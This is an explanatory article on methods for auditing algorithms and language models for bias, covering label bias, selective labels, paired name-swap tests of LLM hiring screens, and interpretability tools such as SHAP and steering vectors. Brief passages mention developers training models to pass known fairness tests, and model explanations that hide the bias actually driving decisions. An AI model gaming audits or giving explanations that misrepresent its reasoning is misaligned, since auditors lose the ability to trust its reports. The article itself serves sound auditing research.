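Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had in total 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

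According to *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), a model picks up the bias in a label to the extent that its inputs reveal people's group membership. The choice of inputs therefore matters too, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* found when it revisited the health case.

### A perfect model that looks biased

Unequal recording can also make a good model look bad. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people commit an offence in each of two groups, and that a perfect model flags exactly those people. The police record half of the offences in group A and a quarter of those in group B. An auditor who uses police records as labels would find:

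| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, offence on record | 100 | 50 |
| Flagged, no offence on record | 100 | 150 |
| Not flagged, no offence on record | 800 | 800 |
| Measured false positive rate | 11% | 16% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 50% | 25% |

The model makes no mistakes, but it appears to be biased against group B. Suppose another model flags only the people whose offences are on record. The auditor would find no errors in either group, although this model misses half of the offenders in group A and three quarters of those in group B. It also flags people in group A twice as often as people in group B, even though both groups offend equally often. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows more generally that a model can have equal error rates on faulty labels and unequal error rates on the true outcomes.

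Arrest records raise this problem. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while the police arrest Black people for drug offences more than twice as often. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that differences in policing matter much less.

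Fogliato and colleagues asked how the COMPAS results would change if some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. For simplicity, they assumed that the police arrest no innocent people and catch every Black defendant who reoffends. If the uncaught reoffenders make up 12% of white defendants, both groups reoffend at about the same rate. In that case, applying their formulas to ProPublica's counts gives a false positive rate between 5% and 29% for white defendants, still well below the 45% for Black defendants.

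Northpointe's defence is more fragile. It relied on predictive values, and under the same assumption the value for white defendants could be anywhere from 59% to 94%, compared with 63% for Black defendants. The two values would be equal if just 33 of the 349 white defendants counted as false positives had in fact reoffended. If more than 33 had, a high score would be right more often for white defendants than for Black defendants.

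### Looking for label bias

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that records alone cannot show whether a gap between groups is real or comes from biased labels. The auditor needs outside knowledge, such as a second measure of the same outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues used laboratory results, and a survey of drug use could check drug arrest records. This works only if the second measure doesn't share the first one's bias. For example, a diagnosis also requires a visit to a doctor, so if Black patients see doctors less often, a count of diagnosed conditions will understate their needs too.

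Some recent methods check the data for signs of bias. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) trains a model on outlines that annotators drew around objects in images, then checks whether the model's outlines differ from the annotators' more often for one group. The method can detect moderate bias, but it becomes less sensitive when the model learns the annotators' systematic errors. The paper therefore treats its results as indicators of possible bias, not as estimates of the true error.

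*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool called AEquity on the health case. With data from 1,024 patients, AEquity compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as possible labels and helped pick the least biased one. But it can only compare outcomes that have already been recorded.

The effort may be worthwhile even when the suspected bias is small. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), relabelling some of a disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative before training models harmed fairness considerably more than removing members of the group from the training data did.

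When good labels are available but expensive, an auditor can combine a small labelled dataset with a large unlabelled one. Gao and Gronsbell (2025) do this in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* by predicting the missing outcomes. In audits of health records and medical images, their method roughly halved the variance of the estimates, about as much as doubling the number of labels would. It suits a hospital whose doctors can review a random sample of records. A lender has a harder problem because it knows the outcomes only for applicants it accepted.

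### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a judge never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can affect most of the data. In 2012, the American online lender LendingClub rejected 86% of the applications analysed in *Hidden Tails* (2026), or 337,277 of 390,644.

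Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from one group and accepts 600, and 60 of these borrowers default. An auditor wants the false positive rate, which here is the share of creditworthy applicants that the lender rejects. The data are consistent with any rate from 0%, if all 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, to 43% (400 out of 940), if all of them would have repaid.

Auditors can narrow such bounds by making assumptions. If rejected applicants would have defaulted at one to three times the rate of accepted ones, the false positive rate lies between 34% and 40%. But auditors can't tell from the data whether that assumption is right. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops bounds for cases where past decisions depended on factors missing from the data.

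Some conclusions are possible even without any such assumption. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in selection rates between two groups. It shows that the available data can sometimes prove that another model would be more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This could matter in American employment law, which can prohibit a hiring practice if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer equally well. The paper does not yet apply the method to real data.

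To get an exact answer, many auditors assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as accepted applicants with the same recorded characteristics. The assumption fails if a loan officer rejects people because of something that isn't in the data, such as a court judgment. It also doesn't help where the lender accepted nobody. LendingClub made no loans to the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660, so the auditor has no similar borrowers to compare them with.

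Lenders often guess the missing outcomes anyway, a practice called reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examined one such analysis of a German bank, which had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants. Of those accepted, 169 defaulted. The paper concluded that the data do not contain the information needed to work out the correction.

### Approving some applicants at random

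A lender can find out what it is missing by approving some applications at random. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, did this for 1,967 applications. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used them to test several corrections. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those accepted in the usual way.

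Kozodoi and colleagues measured how well models ranked borrowers by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Estimates based only on accepted applicants were off by about 0.12. The researchers' method was off by about 0.01. It repeatedly draws possible outcomes for the rejected applicants, using prior estimates of their risk, and averages the results. In simulations, the method became less accurate as the risk estimates got worse, but it was still more accurate than ignoring the rejected applicants. The study didn't test how well the method measures gaps between groups.

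Random approval requires very few assumptions, as long as chance alone decides who gets a loan. But it costs the lender money, and the sample may contain too few members of a small group. Courts could not reasonably use the same method, because it would mean releasing dangerous defendants at random.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

However, courts often assign judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) uses this variation to study bail in New York City. Suppose some judges release 80% of defendants, and 30% of those released miss court or get arrested again. For judges who release 90%, suppose the figure is 33%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 36%. Since each judge sees a similar mix of people, 36% is an estimate for all defendants,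 including those who stayed in jail.

Using 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges, the researchers estimated this rate at 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. They then trained a model and set it to recommend release for 73% of defendants, the same share that the city's judges released. The model's release rate was 7.9 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants who would have behaved the same way. Most of the gap came from defendants who would have missed court or been arrested. The researchers estimated that the model would have released about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants.

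An audit of released defendants alone would have put the gap only 1.2 points lower, so the missing labels had little effect in this case. The method assumes that judges see similar defendants and that the trend continues up to a release rate of 100%. It also doesn't correct biased labels. An arrest still counts as misconduct, so any bias in policing remains in the results.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) instead fills in outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. If they nearly always reject a certain kind of case, the method assumes that those cases would have turned out badly. This is risky in an audit for bias, because a prejudice that all the experts share would become part of the labels.

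### Should an audit examine the objective?

Every method so far takes as given the outcome that the model should predict. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it starts after an institution has chosen its objective. They want auditors to identify who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and why each proxy represents the underlying goal. Their main example is the health algorithm, although they present the rise to 46.5% as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

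It is often unclear what a model should predict. A lender, for example, has to decide how many missed payments count as a default, and *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) describes how such choices can change the gap in selection rates between groups. There may also be a good reason to avoid prediction. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) warns that looking for a less discriminatory algorithm should not replace looking for less discriminatory alternatives, which may include not using an algorithm.

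The reply is that choosing an objective is a policy judgement, which measurement alone cannot settle. In the health experiments, the model trained on cost captured more future spending, while the one trained on chronic conditions captured more illness. These results don't show whether a hospital should save money or help the sickest patients. Calling a decision "optimal" doesn't settle this either, because any decision is optimal under some suitably chosen objective, as *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) points out. An auditor who rejects a lawful objective is applying personal values, and it is fair to ask who gave the auditor that authority.

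But whether a label fits the organisation's stated purpose is largely a factual question. The health algorithm was supposed to find patients with complex health needs, and Obermeyer and colleagues could show that cost was a biased measure of those needs without deciding what the programme should be for. If the hospital had openly wanted to reduce spending, cost would have been easier to defend, and critics would have had to object to the aim itself. An auditor can test several reasonable labels and publish the results. The hospital's managers would then have to choose a label knowing that one puts nearly twice as many Black patients in the top 3% as another.

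## What can be learned by changing one detail of the input?

A paired test compares a model's answers to two inputs that differ only in a group signal. For example, an auditor could submit the same job application under the names Emily and Lakisha. If the model consistently scores one version higher, the name must be the cause. The auditor doesn't need labels showing the correct score, because the test only compares the two scores. The auditor also doesn't need to know the applicants' real race or sex, because the auditor assigns the group signal.

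Social scientists and government agencies have tested human decision-makers this way for at least fifty years, as Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) note in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. Gaebler and colleagues call tests with written material "correspondence experiments", to distinguish them from studies that send actors to interviews. In the best-known correspondence experiment, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Résumés with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

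### Why pairs need less data

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so researchers send different résumés and assign the names at random. A language model that handles each query separately can't notice, so the auditor can submit exactly the same application twice. Differences in quality between applicants then cancel out. Suppose a screening model gives these results:

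| | Selected under a woman's name | Rejected under a woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Selected under a man's name | 38% | 12% |
| Rejected under a man's name | 2% | 48% |

The selection rates are 50% for men's names and 40% for women's names. If *b* and *c* are the shares of applications selected only under the man's name and only under the woman's, the number of applications needed to detect the gap with 80% power is about

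*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ) / (*b* − *c*)²

With *b* at 0.12 and *c* at 0.02, an auditor needs 102 applications, each submitted twice. Detecting the same gap by comparing separate groups of men and women would require 385 applications from each group.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) defines the usual measure of bias as the average result over all test cases with one group's signals, minus the average with the other's. Effects in opposite directions cancel out. If the model selected 7% of applications only under the man's name and another 7% only under the woman's, this measure would be zero, even though changing the name changed the outcome for 14% of applications. Some of these changes could be random, because language models often give different answers to the same question. The auditor can check this by submitting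 some applications twice, unchanged.

### An audit with real job applications

An early audit of language models, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), used templates for decisions about insurance and other matters. The researchers filled in different ages, races and genders and compared how likely the model was to answer "yes".

Gaebler and colleagues used real applications instead. They obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs from a large school district in Texas through a public records request, and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They then followed these steps:

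1. Remove the applicant's name, title, pronouns and college, along with other clues, such as a mention of a husband.
2. Create eight versions of the application, one for each combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) and two genders. Each gets a matching name and pronouns, and one of three similar Texas universities chosen at random.
3. Ask a language model to summarise the applicant's qualifications and give a hiring score from 1 to 5.
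4. Compare the average scores of the versions.

To choose the names, the researchers trained a model to predict race and gender from 100,000 names on North Carolina's voter list, then kept the 20 most distinctive for each group. They also asked the language models to identify the invented applicants' race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

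Before the paired test, Gaebler and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's scores for the real applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants got the top score more often than white applicants, but white applicants more often scored at least 4. The estimates were imprecise, and the applicants may also have differed in quality. The paired test eliminated differences in quality, and the eight models in it generally scored women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. Knowledge at Wharton, which summarised a later version with 11 models, describes the differences as often just a few percentage points.

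That later version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that the differences come from post-training, the stage in which developers try to correct a model's biases. But the researchers didn't test this, and other studies have found gaps in the opposite direction. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés, in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. A comparison by race alone could have missed this pattern. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that these gaps were only 1% to 2%.

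### What a name swap misses

If an employer's software deletes names and pronouns before an application reaches the model, a test that swaps names will find no effect. But the model could still put one group at a disadvantage through other details, such as previous jobs.

Gaebler and colleagues removed these signals from the real applications, and the impact ratios changed relatively little. A simple model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from what remained. The health algorithm in the previous section didn't use race, so changing a patient's recorded race would have left every score the same, even though the tool underestimated how ill Black patients were.

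Dialect can also reveal someone's background. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) reports that language models can associate English dialects with stereotypes. An auditor who changes only the name on a cover letter leaves its dialect unchanged.

Name swaps also fail to detect when a system is less accurate for one group than another. According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), the leading speech-to-text systems transcribe Black speakers much less accurately than white ones, and some companies use such software to transcribe and score job interviews. Gaebler and colleagues used software to transcribe their interviews. If it garbled one applicant's answers, all eight versions of that application contained the same errors, so comparing them could not reveal the harm.

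A developer who knows which tests to expect can also train a model to pass them. Cyberey and colleagues warn that a model may then ignore explicitly gendered words but still treat people differently because of other words that imply gender. They propose altering the information about gender inside the model instead of in the text.

### How the prompt changes the result

Karvonen and Marks tested whether simple prompts give a misleading picture of how a model would behave in a real hiring process. They changed the names on real résumés from information technology workers and asked models whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

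The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. The table shows the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants for leading commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged over the four instructions:

| Prompt | Answer format | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes or no | Near zero |
| With details about Meta | Yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
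| With details about Meta | Reasoning, then yes or no | None measurable |
| With details about Meta, "only accept candidates in the top 10%" | Reasoning, then yes or no | Gap returns |

For one freely available model, Mistral Small 24B, the details about Meta raised the gap from 2 to 11 points. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description were responsible, but the gaps were about as large after they removed those phrases.

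The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. For 63 résumés, one model changed its decision when the researchers changed only the race or gender signal, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Someone who read the explanations without comparing pairs of résumés would have missed the bias.

Part of the variation could come from the cut-off between yes and no. A small preference changes the answer only for applicants close to that cut-off. If a name shifts an applicant's score by a tenth of a point, and 5% of applicants are within a tenth of a point of the cut-off, the gap is five percentage points. A new instruction could move the cut-off to where only 1% are that close, and the gap would shrink to one percentage point with the same preference. Very strict cut-offs can hide a preference almost completely. With the "top 10%" instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone,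 so Karvonen and Marks used an older version of the model for that test.

Gaebler and colleagues found more stable results. They reworded their prompt by translating it into another language and back, left out the interviews, replaced the school district with a mostly white one, and added official guidance on discrimination. None of this changed the general pattern. But they tried these variations only on GPT-3.5, and they measured average scores on a five-point scale, which can show a preference even when no applicant crosses a cut-off.

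The order of the applicants matters when a model chooses between them. In a report for the Manhattan Institute (2026), Rozado found that most models were considerably more likely to choose the candidate listed first for a favourable outcome. If a model picks the first candidate 60% of the time and the auditor always lists the man first, the test will show a false 20-point preference for men. The auditor can avoid this error by running every pair in both orders.

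An auditor should therefore use the employer's actual prompt, company information and answer format. Karvonen and Marks's own tests, however, typically left out detailed job descriptions. They also compared only Black with white applicants and men with women. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the size and direction of the gaps may differ in newer ones.

### Changing a voice or a face

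*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the advice that models that take spoken input gave to speakers with different accents. A language model judged each answer's helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and accent had no significant effect across 2,880 ratings (p = 0.33). When the judge instead had to choose between two answers, those given to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of the time and lost to every other accent.

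Most of the individual ratings were 3, so the scale was too coarse to register subtle differences. In a forced choice, an answer that is always very slightly better will win every comparison, even if both answers would be rated 3. The 31.6% therefore shows that the answers were less helpful fairly consistently, but not by how much. The ratings for each model give a better idea of the size. With LFM2-Audio, answers to Southern British speakers scored 0.59 points higher than answers to Eastern European speakers, while the largest difference between accents with another model was 0.14 points.

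The choice of question also affects what an audit finds. The judge called a tie in 88% of direct comparisons of respectfulness, so an audit that checked only for rude or condescending answers would have found little.

*VIBE* (2026) found that accent bias also depended on the task. In a test with recordings of 24 speakers, models averaged 8.25 on its bias scale when giving advice and 1.97 when reviewing job candidates. The models ranked similarly on a second set of recordings (a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be the same order), so the differences between them were probably not just chance. But the 24 speakers came from several language groups, so there were only a few voices for each accent. Recordings of two people reading the same sentence also differ in pitch, speed and sound quality, so changing the speaker is a less exact test than changing a name in a text.

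Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the picture instead of the voice. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues paired the same recordings of native speakers with images of people of different apparent races and asked models to judge the speakers' language proficiency. Because the sound is the same, any consistent difference in the scores must come from the image. The effects differed between English and Korean.

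Details unrelated to any group can affect a model's output more than the demographic detail being tested. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models that process speech and found them relatively robust to the speaker's demographic characteristics but highly sensitive to the language and to the order of the answer options. An auditor who doesn't hold these constant could mistake their effects for bias.

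### Does a name signal race or class?

A name can suggest more than race and gender. Names go in and out of fashion, so Gladys suggests an older woman than Chloe does. The names parents choose also vary with their education and income. If a model scores an applicant lower under a typically Black name, it may be because the name suggests a poor background.

The choice of names can make this problem worse. In a 2017 survey by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis, people were less likely to recognise a name as Black if it was more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. Auditors who pick the names that signal race most clearly may therefore pick names that also suggest a poorer background. Gaebler and colleagues' method of keeping the 20 most distinctive names carries this risk. Less distinctive names reduce the risk but make the test understate any gap. If the model assigns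 10% of each group's names to the other group, a true gap of ten points will look like a gap of eight.

One reply is that the rest of an application gives better evidence of age and class than the name does. If both versions show the same graduation year, college and work history, the model should be less likely to infer age or class from the name. Gaebler and colleagues assigned colleges at random for all groups, so a more prestigious college couldn't explain the gaps. Still, two people with the same degree can have had very different childhoods, and their names may hint at the difference.

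Auditors can also check whether another signal of race has the same effect. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. They compared two historically Black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, with two mostly white ones of broadly similar standing in the same cities, Georgetown and Emory. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges. Karvonen and Marks concede that a college may also signal prestige, region or academic focus. Their main evidence that race was responsible is that the gap shrank greatly when they neutralised information about race inside the models. But they had used names to help locate this information, so it could include associations with class too.

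Someone with a typically Black name who loses an interview because of it is worse off whether the model associated the name with race or with poverty. But this distinction matters to a developer who wants to fix the model, and to anyone who claims to have measured "the effect of race". A paired test measures the effect of particular names in particular applications. It leaves out the effects of race on a person's schooling and earlier jobs, because both versions of the application contain the same history.

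### Measuring unequal accuracy with fewer queries

Measuring unequal accuracy requires labelled cases and can take thousands of queries, which cost money. Hartmann and colleagues designed their query-saving method, Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA), for models that give each case a score, such as a hate-speech detector.

BAFA measures accuracy with the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. If a detector has an AUC of 0.90 for comments about one group and 0.76 for comments about another, the gap is 0.14.

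The method works as follows:

1. Query the audited model on a small starting sample that includes cases from each group.
2. Train a surrogate, a small language model that imitates the audited one, to reproduce the scores received so far within a set tolerance while making the gap between the groups as large as possible. Train another to do the same with the smallest possible gap.
3. Treat these two gaps as the upper and lower limits for the true gap. If half the distance between them is within the desired precision, stop and report the midpoint.
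4. Otherwise, run both surrogates on the remaining cases. Query the audited model on the cases where they disagree most, then return to step 2.

Suppose the two surrogates' gaps are 0.05 and 0.25 after the first round. The estimate is then 0.15, give or take 0.10. Each new answer rules out some of the surrogates that fitted the earlier answers, so the limits move closer together. BAFA skips cases on which the two surrogates already agree, because the auditor would learn little from them.

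BAFA needed an estimated 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling to audit the hate-speech detector to a precision of 0.02. That estimate is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for stratified sampling, which draws cases at random within each group, ran from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. The detector's bias was also large and deliberately planted.

Hartmann and colleagues' second test was more realistic. GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, predicted people's occupations from short biographies, and the researchers compared its accuracy for women and men. BAFA needed 340 queries to estimate the accuracy gap to within 0.02, while stratified sampling needed 1,748. To estimate it to within 0.05, BAFA needed 148 queries and stratified sampling needed 212. But the true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who assumed there was no gap would have been within 0.05 without any queries.

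BAFA did worse than ordinary sampling in the first 100 to 120 queries of this test, so it is a poor choice for a very small audit. The query counts are based on when the average error over 20 runs fell below the target, but a real auditor doesn't know the error and has to rely on the limits from the surrogates. These limits contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the hate-speech detector, but were less reliable for GPT-4.1-mini, which differs greatly from the small surrogates. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the limits as a guarantee in such cases.

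The method reduces the number of queries an auditor needs, but not the number of labeled cases. In each test, the researchers already knew the correct label and group for a pool of about 50,000 cases. An auditor who has to create such a pool could easily spend more on it than on the queries. Retraining the surrogates in every round also takes a lot of computing power, which Hartmann and colleagues admit conflicts with their aim of making audits affordable for journalists and civil society groups.

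## Does looking inside the model improve an audit?

A paired test can show that changing a name changes a model's answer, but not how it does so. Many auditors would like to know which details a model relied on, and ideally to confirm that race was not one of them. The two best-known tools for this, LIME and SHAP, divide the credit for a prediction among the input's features. Other methods examine or alter the model's internal activity, which requires white-box access.

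### How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction with a simple formula that imitates the model on similar inputs:

1. Create many variations of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text.
2. Query the model on each variation.
3. Give more weight to the variations closest to the original.
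4. Fit a linear formula with a limited number of features to the weighted answers. The coefficients of this formula are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The model correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host", which the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. LIME describes the model only near one case, however, and its linear formula will fit poorly if the model's answers vary in a complicated way even there.

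*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are one person's features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's score for that person and its average score. SHAP reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change it makes to the expected score. Because the credit can depend on the order, SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

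Suppose a lender's model gives 60 points to applicants from the north of a city and 40 to those from the south, and ignores everything else. Groups A and B are equally large, and 80% of A but only 20% of B live in the north. The average score is 50, so for an applicant from group A who lives in the north, SHAP has 10 points to divide:

| Order | Credit for group | Credit for area |
|---|---|---|
| Group first | 6 (from 50 to 56) | 4 (from 56 to 60) |
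| Area first | 0 | 10 (from 50 to 60) |
| Average | 3 | 7 |

The applicant's group gets three points of credit, although the model never uses it, because knowing the group helps to predict where the applicant lives. To save computation, users of SHAP often assume that the features are unrelated. Under that assumption, a feature's credit in a linear model is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average value. The group has a weight of zero, so it gets no credit, and the area gets all 10 points.

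LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP need only black-box access, because they explain a model by querying it rather than examining its internals.

### Why a low weight on race doesn't clear a model

The lender in the example gives group A an average of 56 points and group B an average of 44, whichever version of SHAP the auditor uses. If it approves everyone with more than 50 points, it approves 80% of A and 20% of B. A SHAP value of zero for the group correctly describes the model's formula but doesn't measure this gap. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes the same point about "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model is fair if it doesn't use protected attributes.

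*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) describes a tool that trained a small neural network on US census records from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000. The average SHAP importance was 0.891 for education, 0.690 for age and only 0.010 for race. But the network's selection rate for one racial group was 0.564 times the rate for the other, far below the four-fifths limit. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race had an indirect effect through correlated features. Some of the gap may also reflect real income differences in the data.

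*The Explanation Game* (2019) describes a simple model for which SHAP makes the opposite error, giving substantial credit to a feature that has no effect on the output. When SHAP divides credit between race and postcode, the result can be technically correct but misleading about the source of the discrimination, according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A model's owner can also make such explanations misleading on purpose.

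Explanations can also change when the developer retrains the model. If two features carry nearly the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, the model may rely mostly on the first after one training run and mostly on the second after the next. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable rankings of this kind in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved that no ranking of correlated features can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning without ties. If two equally good models rely on the features in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the features tied. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties.

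They conclude that audits using SHAP to look for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated, and compare the result to a coin flip. This conclusion is too strong for an audit of a single deployed model, because the model doesn't change during the audit. As they acknowledge, SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each individual model. Their result matters more to a developer who finds that a model relies on income instead of postcode and expects the next version to do the same.

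An auditor should therefore measure the gap by comparing outcomes, and use LIME or SHAP afterwards to decide which features to investigate.

### Looking for biased neurons

Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari's tool also looks inside the network it trains. It forces individual neurons on or off and records how much this changes a score for discrimination against individuals. On the census data, this pointed to three neurons in the second layer.

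However, the paper's definition of the score has a serious flaw. The tool varies a person's protected attributes, averages the predictions and measures how uncertain the average is. A network that gives everyone a 50% chance, whatever their race or sex, would get the maximum score of 1 bit. This may explain an odd result on a German credit dataset, where the tool flagged all 200 people it tested as victims of discrimination, although changing their age and sex made little difference. On average, the lowest chance of a favourable prediction was 94% of the highest. Neurons that raise this score may simply make the network less certain.

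### Shifting a concept inside the model

Cyberey and colleagues use white-box access to change a concept such as gender inside a language model instead of in the text. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model behave as if the text were, for example, more feminine or more masculine.

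Their audit for gender works like this:

1. Run the model on sentences with feminine, masculine and neutral associations, and record its activations.
2. Calculate the direction from masculine to feminine, giving more weight to sentences that the model itself associates strongly with one gender.
3. Remove explicit mentions of gender from the test cases. As the model processes each case, cancel whatever gender signal remains along this direction and add a chosen amount, from −1 (masculine) to +1 (feminine).
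4. Record the model's prediction at 11 settings in this range and fit a straight line. The slope is the model's sensitivity to gender.

For race, they calculated the direction from texts in African American and mainstream white English.

They applied the method to four simulated decisions: convicting and sentencing defendants, rating loan applicants, admitting students and answering medical exam questions about patients. They tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Ministral, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and specialised models for law, finance and medicine. For admissions and medicine, steering and ordinary black-box tests both found little bias, with differences below one percentage point for most models. This suggests that steering doesn't find bias everywhere. The results for loans and trials were very different.

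The loan task used 1,000 real German applicant profiles. In the black-box test, the researchers stated each applicant's gender in the prompt. For Llama 3.1, this changed the probability of a "bad" credit rating by only 0.7 percentage points, while steering changed it by 5.1. To check which figure was more accurate, they ran another black-box test that indicated gender through first names instead. The table shows how much higher the probability of a bad rating was for women than for men, in percentage points. A negative number means that a bad rating was less likely for women.

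| Model | Gender stated | Most gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Finance version of Llama 3 | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering reveals real risks that the first test missed. The results with names support this for Llama 3.1 and for the finance model, where the first test pointed in the opposite direction. For Qwen2.5, stating the gender revealed slightly more bias than steering did. The agreement for Llama 3.1 appeared only with names that belong almost exclusively to one sex. When the researchers included slightly less distinctive names, the gap shrank to 1.3 points.

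The test with names is itself a black-box test, so better inputs could have revealed most of the bias without white-box access. Steering may still have helped by showing the researchers that there was something to look for.

The sizes of the black-box and steering figures are also hard to compare. A black-box figure is the difference in the prediction between two versions of an application, while the steering figure is the change for one unit of steering. Moving from fully masculine to fully feminine changes the prediction by about twice the steering figure. The researchers scaled the vector using a separate set of sentences, which they note may not resemble the cases in a real audit, and the length of a unit depends on those sentences.

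### Conflicting results on race

In the trial task, the model had to convict or acquit a defendant when the only evidence was something the defendant had said, in either African American or mainstream white English. The researchers compared two black-box tests, one that changed the dialect and one that stated the defendant's race, with two steering vectors calculated from different collections of text. The table shows the difference in conviction rates in percentage points, where positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants.

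| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Saul (legal model) | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

The two steering vectors always show the same direction of bias, and for the three general models they also give similar sizes. Cyberey and colleagues present this as evidence that steering is more robust than black-box testing. But the most striking result, 19.7 points for the legal model, falls to 4.6 with the second vector. The researchers suggest this is because the two vectors come from different layers of the model and have different scales.

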